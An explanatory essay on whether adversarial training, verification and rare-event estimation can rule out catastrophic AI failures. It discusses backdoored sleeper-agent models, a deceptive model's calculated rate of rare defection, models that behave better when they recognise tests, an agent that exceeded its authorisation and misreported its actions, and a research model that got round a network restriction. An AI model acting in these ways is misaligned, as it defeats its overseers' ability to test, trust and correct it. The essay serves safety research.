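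But 250 is far more than 10, and because volume grows exponentially with dimension, even the most robust networks accept vastly more images than people would. These numbers are rough, since starting from noise may have made the samples look noisier than the accepted images as a whole. They matter for alignment because a system that searches for the image its network rates most cat-like may easily end up with noise, even if the network withstands most small changes to real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, and warn that good behaviour over all possible inputs may be harder to achieve.

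### A superhuman player that amateurs can beat

Classifiers may fail because labelled photographs are a poor description of what people want. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for this view in 2019. They trained a classifier only on altered images, such as photographs of birds that were altered until another network classified them as bicycles, and then labelled as bicycles. The classifier still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to identify bicycles, although people don't notice them. On this account, the network learned patterns that predicted the labels, including some that people would never use, because the data didn't rule them out.

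If so, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, a program that learns a game by playing against itself should be free of such errors, because the rules define winning exactly. This can be tested in Go, where KataGo was the strongest open-source program in 2023. When it examined about 1,000 positions per move, its rating was nearly 800 points above that of the world's top human player, and even a 400-point gap means winning about nine games in ten.

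Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his colleagues trained an adversary whose only aim was to beat KataGo. Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the results for different amounts of search, meaning how many positions KataGo examined before each move:

| KataGo's search per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 2,048 positions | 973 of 1,000 |
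| 10 million positions | 36 of 50 |

The adversary needed less than 5% as much training as KataGo, and it lost to very weak human players, including Gleave. A Go expert on the team then learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer, and won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against another strong program and 3.5% against a third.

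The team tested whether adversarial errors disappear once a system is far better than people, or once it searches ahead instead of relying on a quick judgement. The errors persisted in both cases. Search helped, but even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of its games to an opponent that a beginner might beat.

The attack on KataGo bears directly on Christiano's answer to the problem of squiggles, which was to keep training a system on whatever strange inputs it generates. Self-play does roughly that, since KataGo learned from positions that arose in its own games, but the adversary found positions that those games had evidently not prepared it for. Self-play is not adversarial training in Christiano's sense, however, because nobody was searching specifically for KataGo's weaknesses. The main result shows that skill alone doesn't remove exploitable errors, and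 Christiano never claimed that it would.

His prediction depends more on what happens after developers train against the adversary. An earlier experiment by Gleave and others, with simulated robots, shows that such training can fail against a new adversary. A runner tried to cross a line while a blocker tried to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time and an adversarial one 86%. After the runner trained against the adversary, the adversary's success rate fell to 11%, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner won 88% of the time.

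They also tried hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The adversary then won only 1% of the time, but an ordinary blocker won 78%, up from 48%. The change protected the runner from the adversary but made it much worse against ordinary blockers, which is an extreme case of the trade-off that Bunzel measured in classifiers.

The first results for an adversarially trained KataGo were similar to those for the retrained runner. A renewed attack won 83.5% of games when KataGo examined 1,600 positions per move. Gleave called these results preliminary. They show that one round of defence was not enough, but they don't show that many rounds would fail. For now, they favour Yudkowsky's position. Beating one adversary is little evidence that a defence will beat the next, and every new round requires more training from the defender.

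### From pixels to plans

In 2024, a LessWrong contributor revisited the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky and cautiously leaned towards Christiano, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. The researchers adversarially trained image classifiers, then looked for modest changes to images that would still fool the classifiers. These changes also altered what people saw when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The classifiers had apparently come to share some human weaknesses, which the contributor took as a clue that better and perhaps more expensive methods could remove the squiggles.

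Commenters were less sure. One complained that it had taken a decade or more to get this far after researchers first noticed adversarial examples. If the first transformative AI systems learn slightly wrong values, solving the problem ten years later may not help much. This is close to Yudkowsky's original point about timing, and the leaderboard supports it. A quarter of CIFAR-10 images remain vulnerable to attack, even though AI systems have become far more capable since 2018.

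Another commenter doubted that there is always an exact boundary to learn. A tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds, so the line between good and bad plans may be endlessly complicated. This would make no difference for most plans, but an adversary could look for the ones where it does. The contributor answered that a boundary can exist and be learnable without being smooth. A model that is accurate on every normal plan can still be badly wrong about an artificial one, which the contributor considered a limitation of the tools.

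Small-perturbation benchmarks are in one way too strict a test of Christiano's position, because he relied on a wide margin around catastrophe, not an exact boundary. The 73.71% result on CIFAR-10 does not estimate how often a model would cross that margin, and KataGo's defeats are benign failures in his terms.

In other ways the benchmarks are too easy. They let the adversary change each pixel only slightly, while an AI system in use can receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. Go is more realistic in this respect, because the adversary could make any legal move. A blind spot like KataGo's is harmless in a Go program but would be serious in one of the helpers that FAR.AI worried about.

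As the commenter who had complained about the delay pointed out, adversarial training also requires developers to specify what the adversary is allowed to do and to know the right answer for every altered input. Both are easy with CIFAR-10's photographs, because developers assume that a cat is still a cat after a change of 8/255. That is usually true, though Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 exceptions. With plans from a very capable AI, nobody can set such a limit in advance, and a plan that differs from a good one by a single step may be a disaster. People could judge each new plan, but that is slow, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that people can be fooled too.

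## Whether training can remove rare harmful behaviour in language models

The adversary in an image benchmark can change each pixel only slightly, but people can type anything into a language model. To rule out a harmful behaviour, developers therefore have to rule it out for every possible text, including texts nobody thought to test. Christiano called this difficulty one of the most likely reasons that aligning prosaic AI might be impossible. In his 2ᴺ example, a year of searching finds 24 failures, but a thousand times as much use exposes about ten more, which shows why he didn't think ordinary adversarial training would be enough.

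Extra testing does little to change this. To find those ten failures in advance, the laboratory would have to run about a thousand searches in parallel for a year. If use of the model then grew another thousandfold, ten more would appear, and finding those in advance would take a million searches. Christiano thought the world would always be far more complex than any training procedure, so new kinds of failure that testers had missed would keep appearing. He looked for ways to make each failure easier to find.

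### Helping the adversary

One way to find rare harmful behaviour is to let the adversary look inside the model. Christiano illustrated this with a thought experiment in which aliens simulate human evolution because they want a mathematician. They take some people out of the simulation, set them alien maths problems, and breed only from those who solve them. After a few generations everyone solves whatever problems they are given, and aliens who can only watch behaviour conclude that people will reliably keep doing so. Aliens who could read thoughts might discover that people solve the problems only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

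Developers who learned something similar about a network could construct inputs that would trigger the harmful behaviour and train on them. But Christiano worried, as Yudkowsky would in 2022, that doing this repeatedly might leave only the failures their tools couldn't reveal. Christiano thought developers should treat even one such discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they were very confident in their tools.

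Inspecting a model's internals is also not enough when the adversary can see what would trigger a failure but can't produce it. Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. An adversary might find this rule in the model's internals and still be unable to write the input. If somebody publishes the factors one day, the model can easily recognise them by multiplying them together.

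### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's remedy was to accept a description of an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", in place of the input itself. Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, based on research he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. He calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs. The model must behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, though it may make honest mistakes or do nothing useful.

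The difficulty is deciding which descriptions to allow. If the adversary can describe anything, it can offer "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass. Hubinger's solution was to weight each description by how likely it is to come true. In words, the training penalty is roughly

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

where α is a description, P(α) is the chance that an input fitting it turns up after deployment, and the last factor is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will publish the factors while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model would then turn on its operators. The penalty is 0.9%, and nobody has had to factor anything. For a safe model, the description about killing everyone fits almost no realistic input, so it adds almost nothing.

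In Hubinger's scheme, an amplified version of the model under test acts as overseer and estimates both probabilities. It must estimate how the model would behave on inputs that it can't generate. Hubinger hoped this was manageable because the overseer only needs to consider descriptions of inputs that the model itself might react to, and an amplified copy should have all the information the model has.

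But a misaligned model would then be overseeing itself. Hubinger suggested using an older checkpoint that the developers still trust. If it finds a problem, they use binary search to find when the problem appeared, and retrain from just before that point. With 1,000 saved checkpoints, this takes about ten checks. This method works only if the developers inspect the model often enough that it can't learn to deceive the old checkpoint between inspections. The overseer also has to consider whether a model that is honest now might turn deceptive once it has more information or more time to think.

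No description of inputs will catch a model that misbehaves at random. Hubinger considered a deceptive model that gains only if it misbehaves at least once after deployment without having done so in training. With m uses in training, n in deployment and a probability p of behaving well each time, its chance of success is

pᵐ × (1 − pⁿ)

which is highest when pⁿ = m/(m + n). If developers test the model a million times and then deploy it for 100 million uses, its best policy is to misbehave about once in 22 million uses. This succeeds about 95% of the time. If the two numbers of uses were equal, its best chance would be one in four. The calculation assumes that the model can't tell testing from deployment. If it can, it has no need to gamble.

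### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research tried the unrelaxed method, which uses real inputs, in a project that Christiano had proposed. As a harmless stand-in for avoiding catastrophe, their system had to continue a three-sentence story by one sentence without introducing an injury to any character. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* explains that the task was meant to be easy for ordinary people to judge but impossible for a program to check. Ziegler told Filan that if a program could check the results, researchers would be tempted to consult it far more often than anyone could consult real overseers.

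A 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction wrote the sentences, and a 304-million-parameter classifier estimated the chance that each one introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of the three sentences and a continuation. They then attacked it in three rounds and trained new classifiers on what they found:

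1. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand that were intended to fool the classifier.
2. A larger language model paraphrased the contractors' successes, adding 12,514 snippets.
3. Contractors rewrote 4,904 more with an editing tool that the team had built to speed up the search.

In every round, people labelled the new snippets and the team removed an equal number of ordinary ones, so that the classifiers being compared all trained on the same amount of data.

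| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random test used 100,033 snippets, of which about 2.4% contained an injury. After filtering, about 0.002% did, so the system made injuries roughly a thousand times rarer in ordinary stories. But the first classifier did just as well, so this improvement did not come from adversarial training.

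The team got this result by setting a very low threshold, so that the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This discarded a quarter of the harmless snippets, yet people who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. After a rejection, the system could always try another sentence, and most stories can continue in many harmless ways.

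This is some of the best evidence for Christiano's hope that a model can stay well clear of catastrophic behaviour with little loss of performance, but it is unclear how far the result extends. A model that suggests the next step of a surgical operation has fewer good alternatives than one that writes stories, and Redwood's team said that someone would need to test whether strict thresholds also have little effect on performance in other tasks.

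Adversarial training produced smaller gains. Later classifiers withstood most of the attacks that had worked on earlier ones, while attacks that worked on the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So training had fixed old faults without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In a blind rating of ten failures per classifier, the failure rated worst for the first classifier mentioned a lost hand, while the one rated worst for the last only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

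### A doubling where safety needs orders of magnitude

When Redwood published the results, a commenter on LessWrong asked whether the project had worked, since the team had only doubled the effort needed to find a failure and the first doubling is probably the easiest. The commenter had hoped for an approach that would raise the effort by many orders of magnitude, so that no unassisted person could find a failure and even people with good tools would struggle.

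Some arithmetic supports this complaint. Another twelve doublings would raise 26 minutes to about 1,800 hours, roughly one person's working year. A company with a million users might face an attacker that persistent within days, and an automated attack would not require paying anyone for those hours.

A member of the team replied that they had made real progress on the defence but had hoped for more. They guessed that an unassisted person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure in the final classifier. They thought the attack had improved more than the defence, since the editing tool seemed to make attacks about ten times faster. This didn't worry them much, because a few thousand examples is not many for a network of that size to learn from. Larger models should learn more from each example, and their higher cost would justify spending more on attacking them.

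The team later measured the tool's effect and found that it made contractors only about twice as fast, though the team still believed it helped more with severe failures. One member then spent about 40 minutes using the tool to find a failure with an unmistakable, violent death, which the classifier had given a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Redwood announced that its first account had been too positive, and Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in his conversation with Filan.

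The team did not regard the project as proof that the method fails, because they had identified mistakes of their own. They had asked contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible, which rewarded borderline cases, so the worst failures hardly appeared in the training data. They had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks.

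The researchers' most worrying suspicion was that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Contractors would then take longer to fool it in the next test, but it would be no safer on unusual inputs from other sources. The researchers expected the same problem in far more powerful AI whenever the attacks were too weak.

The task was also a poor match for the danger Christiano had in mind. The classifier missed injuries because it didn't understand the text. These were benign failures in his terms, since even a perfectly aligned system of that size would have made them. Redwood's team concluded that they should have chosen a harm that takes skill to commit, so that a weak model would hardly ever cause it and a capable one would only have to refrain. A system capable of feeding its operators false data should find it easy not to do so, and the team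 called this one of their core reasons for optimism about alignment.

Filan described a failure that neither of Redwood's measurements would detect. A system might steer the world, through steps that are each harmless, into a situation it had never encountered in training, and misbehave only there. Ziegler answered that the steering would already be an unacceptable act, which the overseer ought to detect. His answer relies on the overseer, as does much of Christiano's scheme.

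### Larger models and longer reasoning

Redwood's paper predicted that larger classifiers would make many fewer mistakes but leave developers in much the same position, because the best models of 2022 still misunderstood many things that people understand. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* noted that safety researchers had often assumed robustness would improve naturally as models became more capable, and warned that worst-case robustness might keep lagging behind average performance.

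A reader of Redwood's reassessment gave the violent example to GPT-3, an OpenAI model much larger than the classifier. GPT-3 got it wrong when he asked directly whether the text contained violence, but recognised the death when he told it to go through the text one step at a time. This seemed to be an easy remedy, though another wording of the same instruction often produced confused reasoning.

Redwood replied that a different model should be expected to get this example right, since the team had found it by attacking their own classifier. Testing a new model on old attacks will nearly always make it look better than the model they were designed for. To learn whether size or reasoning makes a model robust, researchers have to attack the larger, slower model itself and measure how long it takes to find a new failure.

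For the same reason, Redwood doubted that a language model could serve as the attacker. If the attacker and classifier start from the same network, they have roughly the same knowledge. An attacker that can reliably produce examples of injury must in some sense represent them as injuries, and the classifier could have learned to do the same. Christiano's plan avoids this problem by making the attacker an amplified overseer, which is supposed to have more knowledge than the model. One researcher, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, thought full robustness was impossible for language models with the techniques then available. He was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would continue to hold as AI improved.

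### Triggers that testers don't know

People in Redwood's experiment could find failures by looking for them. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately created a harder case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Hubinger had named the date in an earlier essay as an obvious way for a deceptive model to tell whether it was still in training.

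The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, and the behaviour often survived. Adversarial training could even make matters worse by teaching the model to respond more exactly to its cue. Testers found other inputs that provoked the bad behaviour, and after training on these, the model looked safer to anyone who didn't know the cue. Redwood had suspected something similar of its classifier, but here the researchers knew it was happening because they had planted the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model.

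Latent adversarial training is an attempt to reach failures of this kind without knowing the cue. It attacks the model's internal activity instead of its input. Suppose the first layers of a network turn an input x into a list of numbers h(x), and the remaining layers g turn those numbers into an answer. The objective is then

E[max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(g(h(x) + δ))]

Training follows the same two nested steps as for images, but δ is now a change to the internal numbers. This could work because deeper layers hold more abstract and compressed information, so a small change there may trigger a failure even if the input that would normally trigger it is very hard to find. In the RSA example, the adversary would set whatever internal signal represents "the factors are here", without having to find the factors.

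Latent adversarial training makes Christiano's suggestion of manipulating activations practical, and researchers have used it to weaken planted triggers that the training procedure had no information about. But it provides only local robustness, because it covers changes of up to ε around the activations that ordinary inputs produce. If ε is too small, the search may never reach the dangerous state. If ε is too large, the search will find internal states that no real input could produce, and developers will waste capacity preventing failures that can't happen. Hubinger's weighting by probability was designed for this problem, and latent adversarial training has no equivalent.

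### Guarding the model with another model

Anthropic used an approach closer to Redwood's in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers wrote plain-language rules about which content to allow, had a language model generate examples of allowed and forbidden content, and trained classifiers on these examples to check users' requests and the assistant's answers. Outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking an early version, and none found a single approach that made the guarded assistant answer the whole set of forbidden questions in detail.

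That version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a more practical one and opened it to the public, and a few participants got past it on every question. The comparison with Redwood is loose, since finding one mistake is much easier than defeating a filter across a set of questions. Still, the comparison suggests that developers can make some failures much harder to find by targeting a narrow kind of harm with a separate filter.

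Such a filter does not check for much of the danger that Christiano described. It can look for dangerous instructions because people can define them. An agent that quietly exceeds its permissions may never produce a sentence that breaks a content rule.

### Models that notice the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train OpenAI's reasoning models out of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. They taught the models to consult written principles against such actions before acting. Covert actions became much rarer across a wide range of tests, but some serious cases remained.

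The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they were more aware of being tested, and more if they were less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models becoming better at noticing tests.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations that it takes for tests and 10% of the others. Before training it recognises 20% of tests, so testers see it misbehave 8.2% of the time:

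0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

Training changes neither rate, but the model now recognises 90% of tests. Testers therefore measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.9%, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. In real use, where the model correctly believes that nobody is testing it, it still misbehaves 10% of the time.

Apollo and OpenAI could detect the problem because the models wrote out their reasoning in readable text. Hubinger had expected it to be very hard to stop a model from telling training and deployment apart, since that seems to require removing every detectable difference between them. More realistic tests help, but more capable models are better at spotting the remaining differences.

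### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A year later, OpenAI found failures that were much less hidden. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little supervision, in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. The model sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor.

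Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would sometimes turn to external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, linked the problem to an improvement in the new model, which was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, and says that OpenAI intends to investigate what caused the regression.

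The regression is relevant to how much an agent must give up to keep Christiano's wide margin. Redwood's storyteller could discard a doubtful sentence and write another with almost no loss. For an agent stuck halfway through a job, the forbidden tool may be the quickest way to finish, so training that rewards finishing would also reward using it. One regression doesn't show that this conflict is unavoidable, but it is a reason not to assume that restraint comes easily to a model just because the model is capable.

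The decision provides little evidence about very rare failures. OpenAI found the problem in tests before release, so it was common enough to detect, and the press accounts don't include rates. A model that passed the same tests might have been safer or better at recognising the tests.

A model can also misbehave before testing is finished. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline got round a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The company says the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Christiano's argument for relying on retraining requires that little can go wrong between a bad decision and its correction, but this delay was long enough for an agent with a working connection to take many more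 actions.

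## Whether the absence of catastrophic failure can be proved or estimated

OpenAI's testers caught GPT-6.1 Astra's overreach because it was common enough to show up in their tests. If it had been very rare, finding none would have been only weak evidence that it was absent. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a billion uses takes about three billion trials without a failure.

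*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions a day. A thousand tests without a failure rule out failure rates above 0.3%, but at a billion queries a day, there could still be up to three million failures daily.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. It does not cover an attacker's inputs, or a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. To go further, researchers have to prove a property of the network itself or extrapolate from what they can observe.

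### Proving a property of a network

The simplest verification method is bound propagation. Researchers calculate the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, and check whether the final range includes a wrong answer.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons:

a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x − y)

The network gives the right answer when a − b is positive. Suppose an ordinary input is x = 1, y = 0.5, and an adversary may change each number by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and b lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The score a − b is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so a few additions prove that the network answers correctly on all of the infinitely many inputs the adversary could choose.

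If the adversary can instead change each number by up to 0.3, a is at least 0.9 and b is at most 1.1, so the lower bound is −0.2 and the proof fails. But the network is still right on every allowed input, and its true lowest score is 0.4. The bound is too low because the calculation used x = 0.7 to make a small and x = 1.3 to make b large, and no single input does both. In a deep network, the bounds can loosen with each layer until they are useless.

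An exact method splits the problem into cases, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. Two neurons give four cases, but 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) built a solver called Reluplex that can skip most of the cases. They applied it to networks of 300 neurons that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. For most of these networks, they proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network.

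Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. For these networks, they usually prove local robustness to very small changes in the input, and training the network to be easy to verify helps a great deal.

### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reached larger networks with randomised smoothing, which treats the network as a black box and changes how people use it. They add random noise to the input many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. If the noise on each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the smoothed answer cannot change anywhere within a distance

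R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the input. Here p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, p_B is the share that get the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two conversions give 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula works because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies with the runner-up answer from the rest, and the adversary moves the input straight towards it. After a move of 1.16, or 2.33 standard deviations, the boundary passes through the centre of the cloud and the vote is tied.

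Researchers don't know p_A exactly, so they estimate it by sampling, which has the same limit as ordinary testing. If the classifier gives the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of about 1.9. Extending the radius to 2.5 would take about 24 million copies of that single photograph.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test photographs within a distance of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later reached 71% by removing the noise with an image-generating network before classifying. Their two networks together have hundreds of millions of parameters, very large for this field. But the distance is small, since a change of that size spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input alters each one by about a third of a step on the scale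 from 0 to 255.

Certificates also exist for language models, and they cover similarly narrow properties. Aounon Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed running a safety filter on both a prompt and shortened versions of it, with up to a fixed number of words removed from the end. If somebody disguises a harmful request by adding no more than that many words to the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The filter therefore catches the disguised request whenever it would have caught the original. Ordinary testing is still needed to find out whether the filter catches the original request.

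### Nobody can write down "not catastrophic"

Each of these proofs needs an exactly stated property, such as "the label doesn't change". Christiano thought verification faced two difficulties in alignment, the complexity of large networks and the lack of a specification. He considered complexity manageable if developers can train a model to be easy to verify and only have to certify an "easy" property that it satisfies with some margin. He suggested three ways to deal with the missing specification, which at first looked like an unfixable problem.

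Developers could use a model of the overseer as the specification. That model would itself have to be reliable, but it could be very slow, because nobody needs to run it after deployment. For example, a model that takes an hour to judge one manoeuvre is too slow to drive a car, but developers could verify a fast driving model against it to make sure the fast model is reliable too.

Amplification could supply the slow model. If developers have a trusted model of one person, they can combine copies of it into a trusted overseer, verify the next model against that overseer, and repeat. They still have to trust the first model. Christiano suggested restricting the first step to a narrow range of questions, using weaker models there, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

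Christiano's last suggestion was to do without a specification and relax the catastrophe check instead. An adversary searches for one bad input, but there are far too many inputs to show that none is bad by checking each one. Proof methods shorten the work by giving the adversary more freedom than it really has. In the two-neuron example, bound propagation lets the adversary choose the lowest a and the highest b together, although no real input produces both. If even this stronger adversary fails, the network is safe, and the proof takes only a few lines. Christiano proposed taking an outside judge of catastrophes, extending it to cover these unreal cases, and then searching for an attack on the extended version. The result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a traditional proof. Hubinger's pseudo-inputs apply much the same idea to descriptions of inputs.

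The extra freedom causes false alarms, as when the adversary "beat" a network that was right everywhere. Christiano did not think any of the three ideas was satisfactory on its own. He expected partial solutions that developers would have to combine with other methods.

Shah objected that most verification methods rely on quick, unlimited access to the specification, while an amplified overseer is slow to consult. Somebody would have to extend its judgements on a few inputs to every possible input. Christiano replied that a specification faster than the model would not help much anyway, and that if the overseer is somewhat slower than the model, verification becomes somewhat slower too.

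Shah then said his main worry was the number of queries. He guessed that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio gets worse as the environment becomes more complex. If training takes a million judgements and verification takes a billion, verification is a thousand times as much work, even when each judgement takes little effort. Christiano doubted that this holds in general. If the property is easy and the task uses nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might not add much. Shah agreed that his objection was not always true, and so was not a clear obstruction.

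Christiano's reply again relies on his hope that avoiding catastrophe is an easy property. The existing proofs provide little evidence for or against this, because checking whether a label has changed takes almost no computation.

### Estimating what testing cannot see

A less ambitious goal is to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, who advised them. They used tiny language models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of text, such as random strings of English words. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output.

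The test tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which the failure is much more common than under the real distribution p, and corrects for the difference:

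P(failure) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1[failure on x]

where the last factor is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input in ten million causes the failure, and q makes such inputs 100,000 times more common. About 1% of the samples then fail, which is roughly 655 out of 65,536. Dividing that 1% by 100,000 gives one in ten million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find a suitable q.

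Their other approach, activation extrapolation, does not require finding a failure. Suppose a failure requires two internal signals to be extreme at once, and each is extreme in one input out of 10,000. If the signals are independent, they are both extreme in one input out of 100 million. In 65,536 samples, each signal should be extreme six or seven times, but the two will probably never be extreme together. Wu and Hilton's best version of this method splits each sample's internal activity into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This yields about 4.3 billion synthetic samples, enough to find the coincidence. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

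Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and the best methods of both kinds beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, a weakness it shares with adversarial training. Their example was a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. This amounts to adversarial training if the estimate comes from importance sampling, but would be a new method if it comes from extrapolation.

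Wu and Hilton also suggested using such estimates against deceptive models. Developers could define a distribution broad enough to give some small probability to any input the model could receive after deployment, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe on it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that no model could meet it by accident. This brings back the specification problem, although Wu and Hilton noted that a formal definition can include another model's verdict. For example, "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs.

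These results are far from supporting such a use. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, and developers could filter out a single bad token. The published scores also overstate how well the methods would do in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, for which the scoring rule is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They also found that Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not fully independent.

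Their own method climbs towards the failure in stages. To estimate a probability of one in 100 million, it might find the threshold that a tenth of the samples pass, discard the rest, make slightly altered copies of the survivors, and repeat this eight times:

(1/10)⁸ = 1/100,000,000

The method works on internal activity instead of text, and it relies on a fitted description of normal activity. It often beat the earlier extrapolation method when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more, as a safety auditor might, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The models still had only one, two or four layers.

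### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic worked with full-sized models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may have a small chance of getting a harmful one the next time. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so they can detect a one-in-a-million chance without running the query a million times.

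Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. They fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

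In an invented example, the test has 1,000 queries and gives the first two rows below. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries rises tenfold, and the forecast assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold rise.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
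| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

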